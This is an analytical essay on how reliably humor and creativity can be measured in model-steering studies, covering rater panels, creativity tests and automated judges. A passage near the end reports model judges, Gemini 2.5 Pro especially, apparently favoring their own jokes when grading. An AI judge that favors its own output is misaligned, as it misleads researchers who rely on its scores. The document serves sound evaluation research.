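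I would guess that 0.25 is closer to the usual figure for one person rating jokes.

At that level, the mean of two raters' scores has a reliability of only 0.4. *Humor Production Promotes Creativity* used two raters to score the cartoon captions.

Larger panels can detect a deliberate change in humor. In *The Neural Correlates of Humor Creativity*, professional comedians and other people wrote cartoon captions, sometimes trying to be funny and sometimes trying to be mundane. Each of 81 raters scored about a quarter of the captions, so each caption got roughly 20 ratings. In every group of writers, the raters found the captions meant to be funny funnier than the mundane ones. The gap was smaller for the professionals than for the controls, and several comedians reported trouble suppressing funny ideas.

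Average humor ratings can be stable even for single words. In *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, people rated how humorous words of Singapore English were. When the researchers split the raters in half, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.91.

### Taste and error

Two people can disagree about a joke because one was distracted or because one dislikes puns. If they rated the joke again, the error caused by distraction would probably disappear, but the difference in taste would remain. A single rating from each person can't separate error from taste, so *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* includes a study in which people rated jokes a second time.

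In an invented example, with differences in how harshly people rate already removed, two people's ratings correlate at 0.2, and one person's first and second ratings correlate at 0.7. Then 20% of the variance is shared opinion, 50% is stable personal taste and 30% is error. The error will look too small if people remember their first answers. Averaging 16 such raters gives a reliability of 0.8, but mostly by averaging out taste rather than error. That is reasonable if the claim is about the audience as a whole. But if steering makes a model's jokes much funnier to half the audience and less funny to the other half by the same amount, the mean won't change.

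*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* argues that researchers should study such disagreements instead of averaging them away. In its case studies of decorated Easter eggs, artists and craftspeople valued beauty and the risk of working on something so fragile, while priests and ethnographers cared about tradition and mostly disliked departures from it. The paper proposes sorting works by the spread of their ratings as well as the mean, so that a contested work doesn't look like a mediocre one. This is a good idea, but the recommended panels of three to seven raters are small for measuring spread. If five people rate a joke, one person misreading it could easily produce a wide spread.

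### Splitting the variance

A generalizability study extends this reasoning to several sources of variation at once. Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error into parts, such as those due to tasks, raters and their interactions (NCME, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides*, 2025).

Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, applied it to 80 people's ideas for using a brick and a knife. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated every idea from 1 to 5. The variance in the resulting scores divided as follows:

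| Source | What it means here | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Writer | Some people had more creative ideas overall | 0.167 | 24.4% |
| Prompt | One object drew more creative ideas | 0.069 | 10.2% |
| Rater | Some raters were more generous | 0.181 | 26.6% |
| Writer × prompt | Some people did better with one object than the other | 0.139 | 20.4% |
| Writer × rater | A rater favored certain people's ideas | 0.008 | 1.2% |
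| Prompt × rater | A rater was more generous about one object | 0.021 | 3.1% |
| Remainder | Three-way interaction and unexplained error | 0.096 | 14.1% |

To compare writers, researchers need only the terms that could change the writers' order. With $n_i$ prompts and $n_r$ raters, the reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{writer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{writer}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{writer×prompt}}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{writer×rater}}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{n_i n_r}}$$

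With two prompts and three raters, reliability is 0.65. Using ten raters raises it only to 0.69, and even infinitely many would raise it only to 0.71. Using four prompts with the same three raters raises it to 0.79.

In a steering study, models take the place of writers. A model may be funny when the prompt is about kettles but dull when it is about weddings. This is an interaction between model and prompt, and only more prompts will average it out. A team with money for 600 more ratings should therefore consider using them on new prompts before adding raters to the old ones.

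Reliability also depends on how raters score the ideas. Hass and colleagues had three other workers give one score to each person's whole list of ideas, which is much quicker than scoring each idea separately, but reliability with two prompts fell to 0.33.

### Biases that raters share

The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything that raters have in common as signal. If humor accounts for 10% of the variance in each rater's scores, and a shared liking for long replies accounts for a separate, unrelated 10%, then any two raters correlate at 0.2 and the mean of 16 raters has a reliability of 0.8. But the variance in that mean is 40% humor, 40% length and 20% noise. With 1,600 raters the noise almost vanishes, leaving half humor and half length. If steering makes replies longer, their humor ratings will therefore rise even if they are no funnier, however many raters there are.

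Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters agreed with one another but shared a bias. Students rated the creativity of collages by children and adults. One group received the artists' true ages, a second received reversed ages, and a third received none. Agreement was high within all three groups, but the two groups that received ages gave higher creativity ratings than the third.

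Information about who wrote a text has a similar effect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a matching version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage of each pair better fitted the named style. The table gives how often they chose GPT-4's version:

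| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. The models showed the same pattern when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain their result. In most steering studies a model writes both texts, so these labels wouldn't distinguish them. But a rater who knows which text is steered, as a member of the research team might, could favor it in the same way, so raters should see the texts without any sign of which condition produced them.

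Order and fatigue can also bias all raters in the same way. If raters grow harsher as they tire and all of them see the steered texts last, they will all rate those texts too low. Giving each rater a separate random order turns that bias into noise. Nobody seems to know how many texts a person can compare properly. Cseh and Jeffries found no study of this question for the Consensual Assessment Technique, although one dataset they discuss appears to have required 3,564 ratings from each rater. The three workers who scored the brick and knife ideas rated 2,091 responses in all over two days and were paid $16 each.

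### Choosing raters to fit the claim

Who should rate a steered model's output depends on what the team claims. Poets should rate its poems if the claim is that it writes better poetry by poets' standards, but people like the model's users, not professional comedians, should rate its jokes if the claim is that users will enjoy them. Kaufman and colleagues make the same distinction with films, where a studio that wants to predict ticket sales may learn more from ordinary viewers than from critics.

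Experts can also fail to distinguish between works far below their own level. Hennessey and colleagues recount a study in which college students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity among each student's three artworks, while professional artists' ratings showed no significant differences. Similarly, raters who find all of a model's jokes weak may not notice when the jokes improve but remain weak. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, suggest raters with intermediate knowledge as a possible compromise. For short fiction, these might be creative writing students.

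Paid crowds are cheap, but reliable ratings on one prompt don't guarantee reliable ratings on another. The Mechanical Turk workers' average ratings correlated with those of an earlier panel at 0.80 for the brick prompt and 0.82 for the knife prompt, but at −0.10 for a prompt about what would happen if people no longer needed sleep. The two panels used slightly different scales, which may explain part of the gap.

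Researchers can also train novices to imitate experts. In one study that Hennessey and colleagues cite, nonexperts looked at 16 drawings along with experts' scores for them, and their ratings of new drawings then correlated at 0.91 with the experts' ratings. Novices trained this way lack the independence that the technique normally requires, and experts still have to score the examples. For a steering study, those examples should include steered texts, because novices who have learned from ordinary stories that dense metaphor goes with high scores may keep rewarding it after steering has put it everywhere.

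## Creativity and humor tests, and what a higher test score shows

Panels of raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often give models short tests that psychologists designed for people. Most of the evidence for these tests comes from comparing people with one another. A steering study also needs evidence that creative work improves when an intervention raises the score, which is much harder to find.

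### Naming unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, excluding proper nouns and technical terms. They have four minutes, though most finish in about a minute and a half. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) introduced the task in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, drawing on theories that creative people reach remote associations more easily or are better at holding back obvious ones.

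A program keeps the first seven valid words and looks up each one in GloVe, a collection that gives every word a vector, or list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. For $n$ words with vectors $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so each term is a distance between two words. The score is the average distance over all pairs, times 100. In theory it can range from 0 to 200, but most people score between 65 and 90.

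One participant wrote bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree. Multiplied by 100, the distance is 77 between bag and bee, 74 between bag and burger, and 76 between bee and burger. The seven words make 21 pairs, and their distances total 1,638, so the score is 1,638/21 = 78, close to the human average. The closest pair is bag and shoes, at 50, and the most distant is feast and office, at 92. Another participant listed parts of the body and scored 50. A third scored 95 with hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin.

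When 50 people took the test twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.73, which is respectable for such a short test. But Olson and colleagues acknowledge that it captures originality better than appropriateness, which is also usually considered part of creativity. Semantic distance has the same limitation in other tasks. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* found that when people responded to a noun with a verb, distance correlated almost perfectly with ratings of novelty but only moderately with ratings of creativity.

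### Uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Test, test-takers list unusual uses for a common object. Olson and colleagues gave people two minutes for each of five objects, including a brick and a rubber band, and computed three scores. Fluency is the number of uses, flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into, and originality depends on how rare each use is in the sample. Tying up hair with a rubber band got no originality points because more than 10% of people suggested it. Using it as a tourniquet got two points, and using it as dental floss, which fewer than 1% suggested, got three. Other researchers compute the semantic distance between the object and the use, or have people rate the uses, as in the brick and knife study described earlier.

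An answer's rarity depends on whose answers are in the sample. Suppose a steered model suggests dental floss in all 100 replies. Each reply earns three points if a researcher scores it against people's answers, but zero if the researcher scores it against the model's other replies.

Scores on the two tests are related, but not closely. In two samples of students, the Divergent Association Task correlated 0.32 with originality on the Alternative Uses Test. The correlation was 0.50 among 57 people who seemed to have followed the instructions without a special strategy, and 0.13 in a larger sample who named only one use per object.

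The link from the Alternative Uses Test to creative achievement is weaker still. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) cites a review of 70 studies that found a correlation of 0.17 between divergent thinking tests of this kind and real-life achievement, or about 3% of the variance. However, *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* mentions several individual studies that found moderate to large correlations.

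If the Divergent Association Task were related to achievement only through what it shares with the Alternative Uses Test, we would expect its correlation with achievement to be roughly 0.32 × 0.17, or 0.05. The true correlation could well be higher, but Olson and colleagues left a direct comparison with achievement to future research. Olson says in Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

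### Writing captions

In humor production tests, people try to be funny on demand. In the best-known version, they write a caption for an uncaptioned cartoon, and raters score the result. In other versions, they complete a joke after reading its first half. There is no standard formula for funniness, as there is for computing semantic distance from GloVe word vectors, so these tests have all the problems of human ratings.

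Cartoon caption tests have an advantage over tests that ask for unrelated words, because writing a caption is already a small piece of comedy. People don't list words like "hippo" and "violin" as a creative act, so scores on those tests are useful only if they predict something else. A good caption is evidence that its writer can produce good captions, but it is weaker evidence that they can write a funny wedding toast, because the cartoonist has already supplied the absurd situation and the writer only has to add a line.

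The caption experiment with professional comedians, described earlier, showed that ratings rise when people try to be funny. Showing that caption scores predict comic success would require comparing them with how audiences respond to the same people's other work. When models are tested, they may also have seen published cartoons and their winning captions in training, since both are online, but using new cartoons avoids this problem.

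### What the 84th percentile means for a model

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, a study that raised models' scores on the Divergent Association Task by scaling their weights, compared the scores with those of 9,297 people. The people's mean was 78.26 and their standard deviation was 6.73. A score of 85 is therefore

$$\frac{85-78.26}{6.73} \approx 1.00$$

standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are roughly normal, that is about the 84th percentile.

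For a person, this percentile is modest evidence of originality on other tasks, because the two tend to go together in people, though not necessarily in machines. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple algorithm that selects words by their distance from one another and can't write a sentence. It scored 94.1, higher than about 99% of people on the same norms.

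Even random words do well. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew ten nouns at random from a lexical database 500 times. They scored the lists with SBERT, a newer source of word vectors that is less sensitive to how rare a word is. No family of models had a higher average than the random lists, at any setting for the randomness of the models' output. (Scores from SBERT are not on the scale of the human norms, so these results don't translate into percentiles.)

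Models may also have learned about a test from the web text they were trained on. The website of the Divergent Association Task recommends taking it "before you learn more about it". In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), naming the test in the prompt raised the scores of Claude 3.5 and Grok 2 by more than one standard deviation, and lowered those of one small model.

Human norms apply only if the test is given and scored in the same way, and often it isn't. *CreativityPrism* (2025) asks for nouns that are "as irrelevant from each other as possible". *Diverse, not Short* (2025) scores the lists with vectors from a different language model, BERT. Neither study's scores can safely be compared with those of the 9,297 people.

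The norms also come from people who took the test once, whereas researchers usually average dozens or hundreds of lists from each model. Averaging makes some difference to the percentile. With a retest correlation of 0.73, people's long-run averages would have a standard deviation of about $6.73\sqrt{0.73} = 5.75$, so a long-run average of 85 would be nearer the 88th percentile. The larger problem is that a single list from each person reveals nothing about repetition. Schapiro and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, their top scorer, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A person who did that would seem to have memorized an answer. ("Quasar" may also break the original rule against technical terms.)

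### More ideas and longer answers

People who list more uses for a brick usually get higher originality scores. In Olson and colleagues' two student samples, fluency (the number of ideas) and originality correlated at 0.59 and 0.63. Fluent people may have ideas that are more original, but having more ideas would produce a correlation even if they don't. Suppose every idea has a 10% chance of being very rare. Someone with five ideas has a $1-0.9^5 = 41\%$ chance of including at least one rare idea, while someone with 20 has an 88% chance. If the scorer adds up points for rarity, the person with 20 ideas also earns four times as many points on average, although the ideas are no better.

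A steering vector that makes a model wordier could raise its originality score in this way. The easiest fix is to ask for a fixed number of uses. Averaging the points per idea also removes the advantage, but scoring only the best idea does not, because a longer list gives the model more chances to produce a good one.

The length of each answer matters too. Olson and colleagues compare using a magazine to "do a collage" with using it to "cut out pieces to glue to a poster for a collage". The idea is the same, but the semantic distances differ. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the program adds up the vectors of the words in an answer. One word has a cosine of 0.5 with the object, and $k$ additional words are unrelated to the object and to each other. If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine between the answer and the object is

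$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{k+1}}$$

With no extra words, the distance is 50 on the test's scale. Adding three words of padding lowers the cosine to 0.25 and raises the distance to 75. In practice, padding can also lower the score if the extra words are related to the object, as "cut" and "glue" are to paper, so researchers should check how length affects the scores in their own data.

Human raters may also give longer answers higher scores, since a fuller description can make an ordinary idea look more inventive. Whether this is a mistake depends on how creativity is defined. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* lists elaboration among the typical components of creative idea generation. A team that claims its model produces more original ideas should compare answers of similar length.

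### Telling people to be creative

Psychologists can immediately raise scores on these tests by telling people to be creative. Sio and Lortie-Forgues name test instructions among the influences on divergent thinking scores that are unrelated to creative ability. Reading an instruction doesn't make people more creative. People who would have written "build a wall" probably look for something stranger, or write down an idea they would otherwise have rejected, which raises their scores without changing their ability.

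Steering might do something similar. A model's default answers are often cautious, and a creativity vector may have much the same effect as adding "be creative" to every prompt. This could still be a real change in the model's disposition if the model answers this way across many tasks for as long as the vector is active, but it would not mean that the model can produce work it couldn't before. To check for this, researchers can tell both the steered and the unsteered model to be as creative as possible. If the gap between them disappears, steering probably changed the model's default behavior but had little effect on its best work.

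Instructions don't always raise models' scores. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, which draws on nearly 200,000 test results from models, reports that scores on the Divergent Association Task fell when researchers told models to answer as creative geniuses such as da Vinci or Curie. Repeatedly telling models to think more creatively pushed them into "fake solutions". When Nakajima and colleagues instead asked models to maximize their score on the test, most model families did better than with the ordinary instructions. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and scoring, but asking for a high score seems to have worked better than asking for creativity.

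### Training people to be creative

Creativity training is a closer parallel to a lasting intervention. Courses typically run for several hours over a few weeks, and many teach people to generate more ideas and more varied ones. Sio and Lortie-Forgues combined 169 studies with control groups and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations. Studies with disappointing results seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this by four methods lowered the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.32. Among the 19 studies that met at least three of four quality criteria, the gain was 0.28 before correction and 0.09 to 0.13 after.

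Baer (1996) found in *The Effects of Task-Specific Divergent-Thinking Training* that training helped most on tasks like the ones students had practiced. Seventy-nine seventh-grade students spent eight sessions on exercises relevant to poetry, such as finding rhymes and inventing metaphors. They and 78 untrained students then wrote a poem and a story, and published writers rated the creativity of both from 1 to 5.

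| Text | Trained students | Untrained students | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems | 3.00 | 2.21 | 0.80 |
| Stories | 2.85 | 2.54 | 0.32 |

The difference between trained and untrained students narrowly missed statistical significance for stories (p = 0.054) and was significantly larger for poems. All the trained students had one teacher and all the untrained students had another, so the teachers could account for some of the gains. A teacher effect would not easily explain why poems gained more than stories, unless the trained students' teacher was especially good at poetry.

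The larger body of evidence doesn't confirm the pattern. Across the studies that Sio and Lortie-Forgues combined, scores rose only 0.04 standard deviations more on tasks similar to the training than on other tasks (standard error 0.10), a difference well within the range of chance. Nor did scores rise reliably more on divergent thinking tests than on creative products such as stories. But these comparisons are imprecise. An advantage of 0.2 for similar tasks would also be compatible with the data, and that is large beside a corrected average gain of about 0.3. Sio and Lortie-Forgues also warn that publication bias may hide real differences between kinds of study.

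A steering team can't assume that a gain on one test is confined to that test, or that it extends beyond it. The training literature is little help because 111 of the 169 studies measured performance only with a divergent thinking test, and didn't check whether participants also wrote better stories.

Higher scores on several creativity tasks can come from separate skills rather than one general trait. In *Divergent Thinking is not a General Trait*, Baer (1994) gave 21 second-grade students divergent thinking training and compared them with 20 who practiced mathematical word problems. The trained students' spoken stories, written stories and poems were more creative. But students who did well on one task were not especially likely to do well on another, and Baer concluded that the training had improved several separate skills. A steering vector that raises scores on three creativity tests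 could also be improving separate skills. That would be useful, but it would give little reason to expect a higher score on a fourth test.

### Whether the tests predict models' creative work

Schapiro and colleagues, who described the word-picking algorithm, also examined whether such tests predict what models produce. They compared 55 models' test scores with their results on seven benchmarks, including three for creative writing and two for how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly.

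More capable models tend to score higher on the writing benchmarks, so a correlation with writing could simply reflect general ability. The researchers therefore predicted each benchmark score from the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and correlated the tests with what was left over. The results for the Divergent Association Task were as follows:

| Benchmark | Source of the scores | Correlation | After removing general ability |
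|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena, creative writing | Users' preferences | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing | One model as judge | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur, short stories | Several models as judges | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Hivemind, varied answers | Semantic distance | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| NoveltyBench, varied answers | Distinct answers, weighted by quality | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The correlations with writing are surprisingly high for a test that consists of ten nouns, and much higher than the test's known links to creative work in people. That comparison is uneven, however, because the model correlations use averages for whole models. Two of the three writing benchmarks rely on model judges, which may share preferences with the models they score. The benchmark based on users' preferences gave the lowest correlation, though it was still significant. Some comparisons cover fewer than 25 models.

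Other tests did worse. The Remote Associates Test asks for a word that connects three others, such as "cheese" for cottage, Swiss and cake. Its correlations with the writing benchmarks ranged from 0.44 to 0.62, but none was significant after adjusting for general ability. Nakajima and colleagues proposed a version of the Divergent Association Task in which all the words must also relate to a cue, so that random lists no longer score well. This is closer to the usual definition of creativity, but unlike the original, it did not correlate significantly with all three writing benchmarks both before and after the adjustment.

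No test significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were. Further training can raise a model's score while making its answers less varied. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, roughly from the 45th to the 68th human percentile, but the number of different words over the same 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. An editor who wanted forty different story ideas might well prefer the lower-scoring base models.

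This comparison is more relevant to steering than the correlations because it follows the same models through an intervention. Models with higher scores tend to write better, but they also differ in size, training and much else, so the correlations don't show that raising a model's score will improve its writing. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a model could get a high score from a memorized list of distant words, from an algorithm in its weights that picks them, or from a general capacity for distant association. They expect only the general capacity to help with other creative work. A steering vector built from high-scoring word lists could strengthen any of the three, and the test score would rise in every case.

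## How well automated judges agree with human raters

An automated judge can score thousands of texts in the time people need for a few dozen, so researchers often compare its ratings with people's on a small sample and rely on it for the rest. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes for 700 prompts. Two automated judges each chose the funnier joke in 25,200 pairs, while three people rated 90 pairs.

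### Three people and two judges on 90 pairs of jokes

The automated judges were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024. Each verdict had to include what made the winning joke work, such as wordplay or timing, and what was wrong with the losing one. The human raters were master's students with some background in humor and language technology. They saw a headline and two anonymous jokes in random order, and chose the funnier one or declared a tie. Ajayi and Mitra picked pairs in which both jokes were funny, to make the choices hard.

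| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---:|
| Two people | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| All three people | 0.42 |
| Llama and one person | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Llama and all three people | 0.43 |
| Qwen and all three people | 0.41 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.51 |

Llama appeared to agree with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another. For two of the raters, the difference between human-human and human-Llama agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.81). But with 90 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a real gap of ten points would usually not reach significance.

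The alphas are also harder to interpret than they look. Ajayi and Mitra write that they coded each vote by the name of the winning model. Leaving ties aside, two people who flipped coins would agree on half the pairs. But alpha estimates chance agreement from votes drawn from the whole set, and if the nine models win equally often, two such votes name the same model only one time in nine. Coin flips would therefore score

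$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{1/2}{8/9} \approx 0.44$$

which is about what the people scored. If the votes were instead coded as "first joke" or "second joke", coin flips would score 0, and an alpha of 0.42 would mean that people agreed on about 71% of pairs. The results for the full tournament fit this second coding: the judges agreed on 82.9% of pairs, and $1 - 0.171/0.5 = 0.658$, which is the published alpha. The 90-pair results could thus be respectable or no better than chance. The plain percentage of agreement would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give it for those pairs.

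### Scores for single jokes

Most steering studies ask a judge to score one reply at a time. Ajayi and Mitra tried this first and gave up on it. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama put most jokes for the same headline in a narrow band labeled "good". For one headline, about whether body wipes work, 15 jokes received only six different scores. Two rambling jokes of more than 160 words shared the top score of 87, while two of the jokes the researchers thought deserved higher scores got 62.

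Splitting humor into four parts made the problem worse. When the judge rated each part from 1 to 5 and a formula combined the ratings, 88.5% of the totals were exactly 70. For 30.8% of headlines, every joke received the same total. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of scores fell between 13 and 16.

Newer judges may spread their scores more widely. But every text in these trials was an attempt at a joke, as a model's outputs are once a humor vector takes effect. A judge may easily separate jokes from serious answers but be unable to tell a good joke from a bad one. Its average score would then rise once the model started making jokes, and stay the same whether the jokes were good or bad.

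### Single replies and averages for whole models

The broadest recent comparison of judges and people concerns personality. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 replies by giving 25 models 20 everyday prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies, except those from their own developers' models. For 300 of the replies, 151 people supplied 906 ratings on the same five traits:

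- guardedness, or caution and refusal
- verbosity, including unrequested disclaimers and offers
- responsiveness, or adapting to the user
- boldness, which covers originality, confidence and having opinions
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgment

On single replies, the correlation between the judges' average ratings and the human raters' average ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When Contreras averaged the same ratings by model, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. The table gives intraclass correlations for single replies and ordinary correlations for model averages, so its last two columns are only roughly comparable.

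| Trait | People with people | Judges with judges | People with judges, single replies | People with judges, model averages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Boldness is the closest of the five traits to creativity. The automated judges' ratings agreed fairly well with people's on which models were bold, but poorly on which individual replies were.

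The judges also agreed with each other far more than the people did. The difference is larger than the table suggests, because the first column describes the average of several people and the second describes a single judge. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the judges agreed more because they read more carefully or because similar training gave them the same habits.

Averaging raises agreement partly by cancelling random errors, which is useful, but it also removes any disagreement about which of a model's replies are better. Suppose people and a judge score four jokes from each of three models on a scale from 1 to 10. Within each model, people prefer the third and fourth jokes, while the judge prefers the second and fourth, which have exclamation marks.

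| Model | People's scores | Judge's scores | Average from both |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 |
| C | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 8 |

The model averages correlate perfectly. Within any one model, the correlation is exactly 0. Across all twelve jokes it is 0.86, which most papers would report as excellent agreement. If a share $b$ of the variance in both sets of scores lies between models, then

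$$r_{\text{all}} = b\,r_{\text{between}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b$ is 6/7, so the pooled correlation mostly describes differences between models. Someone could rely on this judge to choose which model to use for jokes, but to steer model B they would need $r_{\text{within}}$, which the pooled correlation doesn't show.

The HumorRank tournament shows a milder version of the same pattern. On each of its two prompt sets, the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order, although they disagreed about roughly one joke pair in six.

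### Easy pairs, wide samples and shared tastes

Many pairs in that tournament were also easy. Ajayi and Mitra gave each model a rating $R$, much like a chess player's, for which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

On the broader set of prompts, GPT-5 had a rating of 1,315 and the small Qwen 2.5 7B had 524, so GPT-5 should win 99% of their duels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated only 14 points above GPT-OSS 120B, so it should win 52%. Two judges that chose winners independently at these rates, without considering the individual jokes, would agree on $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 98\%$ of the duels between GPT-5 and Qwen, but on only 50% of those between Gemini and GPT-OSS. A high overall rate of agreement may therefore come largely from duels between models with very different ratings. Steered and unsteered replies from one model are often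 closer in quality than replies from GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Sampling can have a similar effect. Contreras chose the 300 replies for human rating partly by the judges' scores, including low-, middle- and high-scoring replies, and notes that this widens the range. As with agreement between people, more varied texts raise the correlation even when the errors stay the same size. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, increasing the trait's standard deviation from 1 to 2 through the choice of texts raises the judge's correlation with the trait from 0.71 to 0.89.

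Leaving out disputed cases also raises the judge's measured agreement with human raters. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked models to find analogies and blends between unrelated things, such as photosynthesis and bread. A panel of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, o3 and GPT-5.4) decided whether each idea was sound. One model described both photosynthesis and bread as "a porous carbohydrate matrix whose air pockets are made by living gas exchange", which is true only of bread.

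When the three judges were unanimous, their verdict matched human judgment 75% of the time. The panel judged 43% of the models' answers to be valid blends. If people and the panel each accepted 43% of answers at random, they would agree on $0.43^2 + 0.57^2 = 51\%$ of them, so 75% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That is modest for questions that are closer to checking facts than to judging taste. Restricting the results to unanimous cases barely changed the ranking of the 35 models, but the ranking could be this stable even if the panel had a consistent bias.

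People and judges can also agree because they share a preference unrelated to the trait. In the earlier example, humor accounted for half the variance in the raters' common opinion, and a liking for long replies accounted for the other half. A judge that measured only length, and not humor, would still correlate with the average of a very large panel of these raters at $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$.

It can be hard to tell whether a judge relies on such a feature more than people do. In Contreras's data, the judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated 0.87 with its average word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Much of this difference may be noise in the human ratings. The people's averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by $\sqrt{0.31}$ gives 0.79. Contreras treats the difference as an example of judges' known bias toward length.

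### Preference for their own jokes

Ajayi and Mitra tested and rejected four other judges before choosing Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B. All four were also contestants. Two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose their own jokes in 87.5% of the duels they took part in, and each ranked itself first.

A model that writes better jokes ought to win more often, even when it is the judge. The fairer comparison is with how often other judges chose the same model's jokes:

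| Judge | Chose its own jokes | Llama 3.3 70B chose them | Qwen 2.5 72B chose them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-5's figure is hardly evidence of favoritism, since both outside judges rated its jokes almost as highly. Gemini's figure is much more suspicious. The differences are rough estimates, because the first column covers only five headlines for GPT-5 and Gemini and ten for the other two models, while the last two columns cover 300. No judge saw the models' names, so any favoritism must have come from something in the jokes, perhaps a style that the model both writes in and rates highly.

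The two judges that passed this screening may not be entirely neutral either. On both sets of prompts, Llama gave its own jokes more wins than Qwen gave them, and Qwen gave the two contestants from its own family more wins than Llama did. These six differences are only one to four percentage points each. Ajayi and Mitra take it as a good sign that Llama placed its own jokes eighth of nine, but a judge could favor its own jokes and still rank them eighth if they were weak.

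In a steering study, the same model usually writes all the texts being compared, so a judge's general preference for that model's style would mostly cancel out. The bias wouldn't cancel if steering moved the text toward the judge's own style, which could easily happen when the judge also selected the examples used to build the steering vector.

### How much agreement to ask for

People disagree so much about humor and creativity that it would be unreasonable to expect an automated judge to agree closely with any one person. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.2, a judge whose ratings also correlate at 0.2 with each of theirs agrees with them as well as another person would. Researchers often conclude from this alone that the judge is as good as a human.

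One human is a poor measuring instrument, however, and a judge can do better. Suppose that a judge captured the raters' shared opinion perfectly. It would correlate with a single person at $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$, more than twice as high as another person does. The two kinds of judge are easier to tell apart when the comparison is with the average of 16 people:

| Judge | Correlation with one person | Correlation with the average of 16 |
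|---|---:|---:|
| Like one more rater | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Captures the shared opinion perfectly | 0.45 | 0.89 |

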